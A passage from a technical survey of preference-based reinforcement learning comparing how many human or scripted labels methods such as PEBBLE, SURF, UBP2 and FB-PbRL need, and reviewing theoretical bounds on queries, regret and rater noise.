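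The experiments covered nine games, with 1,133 to 6,800 labels, mostly from a scripted teacher. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, even counting the expert's playing time, which was 12 to 84 minutes per game by the paper's frame counts. They made results worse on Enduro, where the expert played poorly.

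Even with all 6,800 labels, the demonstrations and the free labels, the agent usually scored lower than one trained with the same demonstrations and the true reward. Its median score across the nine games was 64% of the other agent's. It scored higher on Pong and Private Eye, but got only 500 against 12,400 on Seaquest, where it never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Ibarz and colleagues also tried contractors as raters. In most games they did about as well as the scripted teacher, but in Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward sometimes favored missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

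An expert isn't always available, and PEBBLE, the algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced, does without one. Before the first query, the agent spends 10,000 time steps exploring. For each state $s$ it gives itself the reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states already in its memory. The reward is high when the agent is somewhere unlike anywhere it has been before. A table robot trained this way would learn to reach, grip, push and drop things without any idea of what they are for. The first clips would then at least show different kinds of behaviour, and the rater's choice between them would be informative.

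### Getting more from old experience and old labels

PEBBLE also trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores every step in a memory and learns from it many times, whereas policy gradient methods discard old experience. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE rescores every stored step after each update to the model. Reusing experience mainly saves interactions with the environment, but it also saves labels indirectly, because a policy that improves faster between two rounds of queries produces more relevant behaviour for the second.

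With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. The researchers also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy gradient algorithm, but even with 2,100 labels it didn't match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. On the four-legged walker, rescoring the memory improved performance a lot, and the exploration phase improved it further. Exploration also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on SAC.

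PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks, but it needed far more labels, with budgets ranging from 2,500 to 50,000. The tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs such as opening a window or a drawer. They probably took more labels because they have several stages. A rater can't say much about how the robot should move a block until the robot has learned to pick one up.

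PEBBLE needed far fewer labels when Lee and colleagues did the rating themselves. They taught the hopper a backflip with 50 labels, compared with 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave one leg with 200. In a standard benchmark, the hand-made reward had produced a walker that got top scores while using only one leg, and they used another 200 labels to teach it to use both. Nobody tried both backflip algorithms with the same rater, and both groups of raters knew exactly what their algorithm needed, so the results don't establish that PEBBLE needs only an eighteenth as many labels for a backflip.

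The learner can also reduce the number of human labels it needs by generating some of its own. In *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), the learner uses its current reward model to predict which clip a rater would prefer in pairs that nobody has rated. It treats a prediction as a label if the predicted probability is above 99% (99.9% on some tasks). It also makes new labelled pairs by cropping both clips in a rated pair to the same length, starting at random points, and keeping the rater's original label.

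The model can learn from its own predictions because the learner predicts the answer from the full clips and then trains on cropped ones, where the model may be less certain. Training on the full clips would barely change their scores, since an answer that the model already gives with 99% probability has a derivative of only 0.01. The predicted labels also make the model more confident about behaviour that no rater has judged. If a confident prediction is wrong, training on it makes the error worse, and lowering the threshold to 95% hurt performance on the test task. Cropping can also make a label wrong, for example when a wipe lost because of a streak in its last half second and the crop leaves the streak out.

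With a scripted teacher, each trick helped on its own, and using both helped most. Park and colleagues added them to PEBBLE, and with 400 labels their agent did as well on the Meta-World window task as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE alone had needed 2,500. Their method matched the true reward on four of six Meta-World tasks. On a walking task where the agent saw only camera images, 200 labels were enough. The tricks may suit Atari less well. Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different method of learning from unlabelled frames there and gained little, and they suspected this was because the reward in these games changes too abruptly between images that look alike.

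Old experience can also teach the agent how its environment works. An agent that can predict the results of its actions can try them out in its head, so to speak, before moving. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train ensembles of networks to predict the next state, the reward, and the long-term value of a state. Before every move, a planner imagines 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, refines the best ones over six rounds, and carries out only the first action of the result. It gives each imagined sequence of $H$ actions the score

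$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \bar r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t \right) + \gamma^H \left( \bar q_H + \lambda_q u^q_H \right)$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $\bar q_H$ is the predicted value of what comes after the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The $u$ terms measure the networks' uncertainty about the reward, the next state and the value, and the $\lambda$ terms are weights that the algorithm tunes as it runs. Because uncertainty raises the score, the agent seeks out behaviour that could be good but that the networks can't yet predict well. Once the label budget runs out, an ordinary policy replaces the planner.

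On ten Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher and 500 to 10,000 labels, UBP2 succeeded in 76% of attempts, averaged over all of training. Two methods without a dynamics model averaged 61% and 62%. A version of UBP2 without the uncertainty terms or the special choice of queries reached only 63%, so predicting next states contributes little on its own. Restoring the uncertainty terms but keeping ordinary queries raised the average to 69%, so the choice of queries accounts for about half of the gain.

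Averaging performance over training favors methods that learn quickly, so these figures mostly show that UBP2 needs fewer interactions. They don't show how few labels would be enough. Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 with fewer labels on only two tasks, where it still performed well. It did worse than methods without a dynamics model on a running task with camera images, and its average success rate on the hardest Meta-World task, hammering a nail, was only 30% with 10,000 labels.

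### Learning before the first label

A person who has opened many windows needs little instruction to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, apply this idea to the reward model. They train it on ten earlier tasks with an algorithm called MAML, which looks for good starting weights. Let $L_i(\psi)$ be the preference loss on task $i$ of a reward model with weights $\psi$. Instead of minimising this loss directly, MAML minimises

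$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

which is the loss after one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on each task. The result may not be a good reward model for any task, but a few steps of training can turn it into one. When new labels arrive for a new task, the learner goes back to these starting weights and adapts them again to all the labels collected so far. Simply continuing from the latest weights worked less well.

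Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on six new Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher, using one twentieth of the largest label budget in PEBBLE's experiments. It solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time, and its final performance matched that of training on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies from real users' answers and tried the method on a physical robot arm.

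The factor of 20 doesn't count the labels for the ten earlier tasks, which a program computed from their true rewards. Someone who wants to avoid writing reward functions would therefore have to write ten of them to reduce the labels needed for the eleventh task. Hejna and Sadigh point out that the earlier labels could come from other sources. For example, if the robot already has a policy for each earlier task, the learner can assume that the window policy's behaviour is better than every other policy's on the window task. They didn't use such labels in their experiments.

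Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, need no earlier rewards at all. Their method, FB-PbRL, starts from a large store of recorded behaviour and never interacts with the environment. Before it sees any labels, it learns two functions from these recordings. The first, $B(s)$, describes each state by a list of numbers, its features. The second, $F(s,a,z)$, predicts the total of these features that the agent will collect in the future if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues the task $z$. (Features collected later count for less.)

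A task here is simply a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward in state $s$ is the weighted sum $z \cdot B(s)$, so the long-term value of an action is $z \cdot F(s,a,z)$, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Once $F$ and $B$ are in place, the labels only have to determine $z$. The Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{z \cdot \bar B(\sigma^1)}}{e^{z \cdot \bar B(\sigma^1)} + e^{z \cdot \bar B(\sigma^2)}}$$

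where $\bar B(\sigma)$ is the average of the features over the clip. This is the weighted sum of features that kept label counts so low in the systems of 2011 and 2012, except that a network has found the features. There are typically a few hundred weights to fit, and the loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution.

General-purpose features may describe a particular task badly, so a second phase adjusts $F$, $B$ and $z$ together. On four tasks with a two-legged walker, using 2,000 scripted labels, fitting $z$ alone gave an average score of 533 out of 1,000, and the second phase raised it to 763. The best of five earlier methods for stored data scored 254. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%.

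Yang and colleagues also compared FB-PbRL with methods that had the true reward for 10,000 recorded steps. On the four-legged robot, FB-PbRL scored 826, while a method that used the same kind of representation with the true rewards scored 562. On the walker, the true rewards gave the higher score, 720 to 699. The methods with true rewards had no second phase of training, so this comparison can't show that preferences are better than rewards. On three existing sets of human labels for robot manipulation, FB-PbRL did clearly better than the strongest competing method on one, about as well on another, and slightly worse on the last.

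Results depend heavily on what the recordings contain. FB-PbRL scored 6 out of 1,000 on a task in which a moving point had to reach the bottom right corner of a square, where the recorded behaviour had rarely gone.

### Label budgets compared

The table lists the number of labels and the kind of teacher that supplied them. "Equal" means the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

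| Source | Task | Labels per task | Teacher | Score relative to training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | People | Nearly equal |
| Christiano and colleagues | The same eight tasks | 1,400 | Scripted | Slightly higher |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | People | From far lower (Q\*bert) to higher (Enduro) |
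| Christiano and colleagues | BeamRider and Pong | 3,300 | Scripted | Equal or close |
| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 900 | The researchers | No true reward exists |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games, with demonstrations | 6,800 | Scripted | Median 64%, higher on two games |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Three walking and running tasks | 1,400 | Scripted | Equal |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Six Meta-World tasks | 2,500 to 50,000 | Scripted | Equal |
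| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Hopper backflip | 50 | The researchers | No true reward exists |
| Park and colleagues, SURF | Opening a window (Meta-World) | 400 | Scripted | Equal |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Six Meta-World tasks, after ten earlier ones | A twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget | Scripted | Equal on all but one |
| Nabail and colleagues, UBP2 | Ten Meta-World tasks | 500 to 10,000 | Scripted | Not reported |
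| Yang and colleagues, FB-PbRL | Four tasks with a four-legged robot, from stored data | 2,000 | Scripted | 826 against 562 for a similar method with 10,000 true rewards and no second phase |

The reduction in labels is clearest on Meta-World, where PEBBLE, SURF and the few-shot method all build on SAC and were tested on similar tasks. Comparisons between other rows are much weaker because the tasks differ and the learners had different resources besides labels: an expert's recordings, ten solved tasks, or a large store of varied behaviour.

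Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person gives 750 labels an hour. At that rate, PEBBLE's largest budget of 50,000 labels would take 67 hours, and a twentieth of that budget would take a little over three. SURF's 400 labels would take about half an hour. These times assume that a person's answers are as useful as the scripted teacher's. If they are only half as useful, as on the worst of the 2017 robot tasks, the times double.

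## How many queries are enough in theory?

Experiments show how many labels were enough for one learner on one task. Theorems cover every task of a given kind, including the hardest, so they can show what increases the number of labels needed. They are much less useful for planning how many labels to collect in practice.

### The formal problem

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, set the problem up in $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks two policies, $\pi_t^0$ and $\pi_t^1$, and runs each for one episode of $H$ steps. It never observes a reward, but it may ask the rater which of the two trajectories is better. $Z_t$ is 1 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. The learner has to keep two totals small:

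$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( 2V^* - V^{\pi_t^0} - V^{\pi_t^1} \right), \qquad \text{Queries}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_t$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in one episode, and $V^*$ is that of the best policy. If the best policy for wiping the table earns 0.8 on average and the two policies run in a round earn 0.7 and 0.5, that round adds 0.4 to the regret. Both policies count, so running a bad policy only for comparison also adds to the regret.

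Other papers ignore losses during training and count the episodes and labels needed for the final policy to come within $\epsilon$ of the best one with high probability.

Most of these results assume a known link function whose slope is at least $1/\kappa$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the examples below, but it grows exponentially with the range. For one-step decisions, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) shows that the main term of the regret depends only on the slope near the best options, and $\kappa$ affects only a smaller term.

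### Measuring the complexity of a reward

The number of labels also depends on how many different reward functions the learner has to consider. The simplest assumption is a linear reward, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \theta$, with $d$ known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. A trajectory's features are the sums of the features at each step. For a table-cleaning robot judged on stain, water and time, $d$ is 3. A finite problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions also fits this form if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then $d = SA$.

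For rewards that aren't linear, theorists use the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which the reward of each new trajectory can't be predicted from the rewards of the earlier ones, because two possible reward functions nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but clearly disagree on the new one. Wang and colleagues describe it as the number of mistakes a learner must make, in the worst case, to identify the unknown function.

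With three linear features, three sufficiently different wipes determine the weights, and the weights determine the rewards of all other wipes. The eluder dimension of a linear reward with $d$ features is therefore about $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. It can be much larger for other rewards. If the reward is 1 in a single unknown state out of 1,000 and 0 everywhere else, there are only 1,000 possible reward functions. But the learner may have to check 999 states to find the right one, so the eluder dimension is 999.

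### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Wang and colleagues use this measure to connect preferences to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their preference-to-reward interface is a program that sits between the rater and any standard algorithm that expects numeric rewards. It works like this:

1. The interface starts with the set of all reward functions that the designer considers possible.
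2. It runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, as a reference.
3. The reinforcement learning algorithm produces a trajectory $\tau$ and requests its reward. If the interface has already scored $\tau$, it returns the same score.
4. Otherwise it computes the lead $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ under every reward function still in the set. If all these leads lie within $2\epsilon_0$ of each other, it returns any one of them and doesn't ask the rater.
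5. If they are further apart, it asks the rater to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$, and repeats the question $m$ times. It then converts the share of wins into a lead by reading the link function backwards. Under Bradley–Terry, for example, winning 73% of the comparisons means a lead of 1.
6. It removes every reward function that fits the measured leads badly (the sum of its squared errors exceeds a set limit) and returns the measured lead as the reward.

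All scores are relative to $\tau_0$, but this constant shift leaves the best policy unchanged.

The number of environment samples doesn't rise, because the returned scores are nearly correct and many standard algorithms tolerate small reward errors. Wang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm needs no more interactions with the interface than it would with the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) lists the same bound in both cases for Q-learning, a standard algorithm for finite problems. The bound is $H^4SA/\epsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar equivalence between comparing whole trajectories and receiving one score per episode.

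The labels stop for a different reason. The interface asks about a trajectory only if plausible reward functions disagree about it, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. After that, the robot can practise for another million episodes without a single question. If $d$ is the eluder dimension and $g$ is the error in the reward that the algorithm tolerates, the total number of labels is at most about

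$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{g^2}$$

One factor of $d$ is the number of trajectories that need a question. The other comes from the repetitions, because the errors in the measured leads add up, so each lead has to be more accurate when there are more of them.

With $d = 3$, $\kappa = 5$, a tolerance $\epsilon_0$ of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula for $m$ gives about 26,000 repeated answers per trajectory, ignoring constants. At 750 labels an hour, a rater would need more than 100 hours to label three such trajectories, whereas the early experiments with a handful of features needed 5 to 40 labels. The proof also requires the repeated answers to be independent, but a person asked the same question 26,000 times would just repeat her earlier answer. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to a variant in which the rater ranks many copies of the same two trajectories at once, but it also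 applies to the basic version.

A limit on the number of labels can be high even if it doesn't depend on training time. For a finite problem where the rater compares single steps, the paper's bounds are $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $\kappa^2H^2S^2A^2/\epsilon^2$ labels. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 1,000 labels per episode. The interface suits problems where the reward is much simpler than the environment, such as a robot with a camera and many joints whose reward depends on only three things.

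Whether the interface can be computed depends on the set of rewards and on the algorithm that uses it. Wang and colleagues give an efficient version for finite problems. For neural networks, nobody can list all the plausible reward functions, so a practical learner has to approximate them with a few samples, such as the small ensembles described in the last section.

P-OMLE is a specialised algorithm for whole trajectories. Its label bound grows in proportion to $d$, compared with $d^3$ for the general interface in the same setting. However, P-OMLE needs a comparison in every round, so the number of labels now depends on how hard the environment is to learn. Its planning step also has to search all plausible combinations of policy, reward and dynamics at once.

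### Trading regret against queries

Searches of this kind are the main obstacle for theoretical algorithms. For example, *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) keeps a set of all policies that could still be nearly optimal and runs the pair whose comparison explores the most. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, even counting only those that ignore the time step. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) avoid the search in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planning for a randomly sampled reward function. They gave what they believed was the first regret guarantee in the field, but it holds only in the limit of very long training.

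Wu and Sun also use randomness, and they obtain a guarantee for a finite number of rounds. Their main algorithm assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the same features determine the probabilities of the next state. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits the reward weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta$.
2. It adds random Gaussian noise to $\hat\theta$. The noise is largest in directions that earlier queries haven't tested. If every queried pair left equal amounts of water, for instance, the weight for water changes a lot from round to round.
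3. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, estimates the future value of each action, and adds noise there too. If it has hardly any data on an action, it assumes that the rest of the episode will go as well as possible.
4. It takes the policy that looks best under these noisy estimates as $\pi_t^0$, and uses the previous round's policy as $\pi_t^1$.
5. It runs both policies and asks for a comparison only if it is uncertain enough about the answer.

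The noise makes the agent explore, because a policy that has a chance of being best will occasionally look best. Once the algorithm has drawn the noise, it has a reward for every step, so it can plan with ordinary dynamic programming. A bonus for uncertainty about whole trajectories would be harder to split into rewards for each step.

Comparing the new policy with the previous one also avoids a problem with drawing both clips from the same policy, as Christiano and colleagues did. As a policy becomes more predictable, its trajectories become more alike, and comparing them reveals little. A fixed reference policy would also avoid this, but if it is bad, it adds the same regret in every round. The previous policy adds less regret over time because it improves along with the current one.

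To measure uncertainty, the learner draws two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, from the same noisy distribution and computes how far they disagree, on average, about the difference between the two trajectories. It asks if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\, (\phi(\tau^0) - \phi(\tau^1)) \cdot (\theta - \theta') \,\big| > \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. A learner can estimate this by drawing many pairs of weights and averaging, without listing all plausible rewards.

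With $\eta = T^{-b}$, where $b$ lies between 0 and ½, the regret grows as $T^{1-b}$ and the number of queries as $T^{2b}$. For a million rounds, ignoring all constants and other factors, this gives:

| $b$ | Queries | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 32 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.032 |
| 3/8 | 32,000 | 5,600 | 0.0056 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 (every round) | 1,000 | 0.001 |

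Halving the regret takes four times as many labels. Going from $b = 1/4$ to the lowest regret takes 1,000 times as many labels and divides the regret by only 32, so $b = 1/4$ looks like a good compromise for a designer with a patient rater.

No algorithm can improve on these exponents for every problem. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound for one-step decisions, a special case of Wu and Sun's problem. An algorithm that always keeps its regret to the order of $T^{1-b}$ must make on the order of $T^{2b}$ queries on some problem. The reason is roughly the same as for testing a slightly biased coin. If two policies differ by $\eta$ in reward, the better one wins only slightly more than half the comparisons, so it takes about $1/\eta^2$ answers to identify it. With fewer answers, the algorithm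 may keep running the worse policy and lose $\eta$ in every round, or $\eta T$ in total. Substituting $\eta = T^{-b}$ gives both exponents.

The hardest problems in this argument have options that are almost equally good. If the best action always leads by a clear margin $\Delta$, the learner can do much better. Sekhari and colleagues keep a set of plausible preference functions and ask only when these disagree about which action is best. Their algorithm needs at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries, ignoring logarithms and a factor of $A^3$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With $d = 3$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 900, however many rounds training lasts. With ten actions, $A^3$ is 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) removes the $A^3$ factor, but its algorithm has to know the margin in advance.

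The table omits factors that greatly increase the bounds. Wu and Sun's full query bound is $d^4\gamma^4/\eta^2$, where $\gamma^2$ is $\kappa$ plus the square of the largest allowed length of the weight vector. With $d = 3$, $\kappa = 5$ and a length of 1, the 1,000 queries for $b = 1/4$ become 2.9 million, or nearly three per round. The regret bound contains the term $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3$, which is over 50 billion for episodes of ten steps, but even a learner that chose the worst policy in all million rounds could lose at most 2 million. So the theorem guarantees nothing for this small robot within a million rounds, although the growth rates are right in the long run. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose.

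The algorithm runs in polynomial time when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the number of actions is finite. For non-linear rewards, Wu and Sun give a second algorithm, which samples a reward function and a model of the environment from their posterior distributions (their probabilities given the data so far). It achieves the same trade-off on average over problems drawn from a known prior. Computing the posterior exactly is usually impractical, so they suggest approximating it by refitting the models to random resamples of the data. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) also explore by randomisation. They use experimental design to choose queries in batches, so several raters can answer at once.

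### Exploring before the first label

A learner that asks questions throughout training needs someone available to answer the whole time. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by collecting all the trajectories before asking for any feedback. Their algorithm, REGIME, first learns a model of the environment without any reward. It then repeatedly picks the pair of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that the earlier pairs don't cover. After choosing enough pairs, it runs the policies, shows all the trajectories to the raters in one batch, fits the reward weights to their answers, and computes the best policy for the fitted reward.

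If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward is linear in known features, the number of labels grows as $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$, which does not depend on the size of the environment. An earlier algorithm, which asks about every pair of trajectories it collects, has a bound of $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$. With $S = 1{,}000$ states, $A = 10$ actions, $d = 10$ features, $\kappa = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls from about 10 billion labels to 250,000, ignoring constants and the dependence on $H$. The agent still has to collect about 10 billion pairs of trajectories, but a designer can reuse them for other tasks whose rewards are linear in the same features.

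Wang and colleagues object to learning the whole reward first because it requires exploring everything, including places that a good policy would never visit. In finite problems, the bound on the number of trajectories for REGIME grows with the square of the number of states, while the bound on the number of episodes for the interface grows only linearly. Which method is better depends on whether the robot's time or the rater's is scarcer.

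REGIME is also hard to compute. Wu and Sun point out that there is no known efficient way to find the required pair of policies, even in finite problems, because dynamic programming doesn't apply. Zhan and colleagues suggest gradient ascent, but it may stop at a mediocre pair, and the guarantee assumes the best one.

Good-or-bad labels allow a stronger guarantee. Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, also explore before asking for labels, but their rater judges one action in one state at a time. They assume that every action is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and that the rater is right with probability greater than $\frac12 + \Delta$. A rater who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin $\Delta$ of about 0.3.

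The learner chooses queries greedily. At each step, it takes the response models whose predictions nearly match on the queries chosen so far, finds the recorded action on which their predictions differ most, and adds that action to the list of queries. The choices don't depend on the answers, so the rater can label the whole list in one sitting. The learner then fits a model to the labels and rounds each prediction to good or bad.

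The number of labels is at most about $H d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the rater's responses. This bound doesn't depend on the accuracy $\epsilon$ of the final policy, because a reward that is only 0 or 1 can be learned exactly from finitely many labels. After that, improving the policy takes only more experience. When the reward can be any number, it is never learned exactly, so a better policy always takes more labels.

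This guarantee assumes there are no borderline cases. If the rater is unsure about even a few actions, $\Delta$ is close to zero for the whole problem and the bound becomes useless. If she is right 55% of the time instead of 80%, the bound is 36 times as high. The guarantee also doesn't cover verdicts on whole trajectories. Kong and Yang mention judging whether a robot's backflip succeeded, which would fit their model only if success were visible in a single step.

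The algorithm can be run on small problems, and Kong and Yang tested it on a simulated one. It needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 without active selection. With a margin of 0.05, getting within 0.01 took about 150 labels and 2,000 environment steps. For a fixed number of queries, raising the margin from 0.02 to 0.1 cut the average error from 0.05 to 0.005.

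### Comparing actions state by state

Some algorithms with guarantees never estimate a reward. Xu and colleagues gave the first finite-time bounds for the general problem in 2020. Their learner starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. At each state, it tries two actions, follows each with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and has the rater compare the two results. A dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons, decides which actions to try next. Once the bandit algorithm has found a winner in every state at one step, the learner moves to the step before.

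If the learner has a simulator that can start from any state, this takes about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. Without one, the learner must first reach each state, which it learns to do by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there. This can be done with the same number of comparisons. Alternatively, the learner can use its experience more fully, which takes $S/H$ times as many comparisons but, for very small $\epsilon$, reduces the number of environment steps by a factor of $H/\epsilon$. The lower bound is $SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, so $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ is within a factor of $H^2$ of the best possible.

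Xu and colleagues don't need to know the link function, but they rely on their earlier assumption about margins of victory. The bounds above also require preferences between policies to be consistent in a stronger sense. The algorithm is easy to compute, but it has to visit every state, so it can't be used with camera images. On a four-by-four grid where the agent moved only right or down, it almost always found the exact best policy from nearly noise-free answers, with a budget of at most 120 episodes. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 115,000 comparisons for the same grid.

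Zhang and colleagues also work backwards, but their rater compares the averages of whole batches of trajectories, as in Zhang and Ying's method. The best action can therefore win even if it would lose most comparisons of single trajectories. The learner stops comparing once every state has a clear winner, so easy problems take fewer labels. The method takes little computation for finite problems. The basic analysis assumes that the rater always identifies the better average.

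If preferences between policies are circular, there may be no best policy. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of policies that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. For the three circular wiping policies described earlier, one such mixture picks each policy a third of the time. They prove that two learners can find a von Neumann winner by playing against each other, and that this is efficient in finite problems if preferences depend only on how the episode ends.

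### An imperfect rater

In most of this theory, the rater's answers are noisy but centred on the true reward. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) also allow the rater to be wrong about the goal. The parameter $\beta$ describes how deliberately she answers. At zero she guesses, and at high values she always picks the trajectory she scores higher. The parameter $\lambda$ describes how well she knows the true reward weights. Her own weights are the true ones plus random errors with standard deviation $1/\lambda$.

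The learner starts with a stored set of a human's comparisons and then runs $K$ further rounds. In each round it draws two guesses from its posterior, each covering both the reward and the environment. It computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies, and asks the human which trajectory is better. Only the quality of the final policy counts, so the learner can explore freely. It does not try to save labels.

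The theory assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that trajectory features are known, and that some policy can reach every state. With a stored dataset of fixed size, the final policy's shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds and labels. The formula also falls to zero as the stored dataset grows, even if $\lambda$ stays low, which looks too optimistic. If the rater mistakes a wet table for a clean one, more of her labels will only confirm the mistake. In the proof, an answer is an error only if it contradicts her own scores, so the formula doesn't account for this kind of mistake.

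The exact posterior has no convenient formula, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximate it by refitting the model after randomly dropping a quarter of the new labels and 40% of the stored ones, and adding noise to the prior. In two small simulated tasks, including mountain car, this method did better than the algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues and an optimistic algorithm that started without stored data. Regret fell as the rater became more deliberate or better informed, and as the stored dataset grew. The approximation needs values for $\beta$ and $\lambda$, which a designer would have to estimate for a real person.

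## When is one bit per trajectory too little?

The bounds in the last section used $\kappa = 5$, which is right if the total rewards of two trajectories never differ by more than 1. That range is narrow. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater still picks the worse trajectory 27% of the time when the gap is 1, and few people would choose a flooded table over a clean one that often.

### Lopsided comparisons

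For a gap of $x$ between two total rewards, the slope of the logistic curve is $1/(2 + e^x + e^{-x})$. The constant $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope. If each of $H$ steps earns between 0 and 1, totals can differ by as much as $H$, and Wu and Sun get

$$\kappa = 2 + e^H + e^{-H}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is about 150 for a range of 5 and 22,000 for a range of 10. The label bound for the interface of Wang and colleagues contains $\kappa^2$, so increasing the range from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 19 million. Dividing all the rewards by 10 doesn't help, because the rater's consistency sets the scale. If she prefers one wipe 95% of the time, the gap is about 3, whatever units the designer chose.

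Suppose the table robot's clumsy first attempt is worth 0, and two later wipes are worth 9 and 10. If the rater compares each wipe with the first attempt, she prefers the first attempt to the 9-point wipe about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to the 10-point wipe about once in 22,000. Only those rare answers provide evidence about which wipe is better, so each wipe would need about 111,000 comparisons for the two rates to be two standard errors apart. If she compares the two wipes with each other, she prefers the better one 73% of the time, and about 20 comparisons meet the same standard.

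If she is careless and answers 10% of the comparisons at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, she picks the first attempt about 5% of the time in both cases. The number of comparisons then rises from 111,000 to 77 million.

### A better comparison partner

Wang and colleagues' interface compares every trajectory with one recorded from a random policy, so the labels reveal less and less as the robot improves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, find the same fault in methods that train a language model by comparing its answers with those of the original model. Their algorithm replaces the comparison partner from time to time:

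1. It takes the original policy as the partner.
2. It trains a new policy on comparisons with this partner, until the new policy's win rate is close to the highest that any policy could reach.
3. It makes the new policy the partner and starts again. If rewards span a range of $R$, it does this about $R$ times.

Each round makes progress even when the partner is terrible. If the best behaviour beats the partner almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate must win far more than half its comparisons, so its reward exceeds the partner's by at least a constant. After about $R$ of these gains, the partner is good enough for the comparisons to be close. Chen and colleagues prove that when an answer's reward exceeds that of the partner's answer by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win probability. Without that condition, the factor could be exponential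 in $R$.

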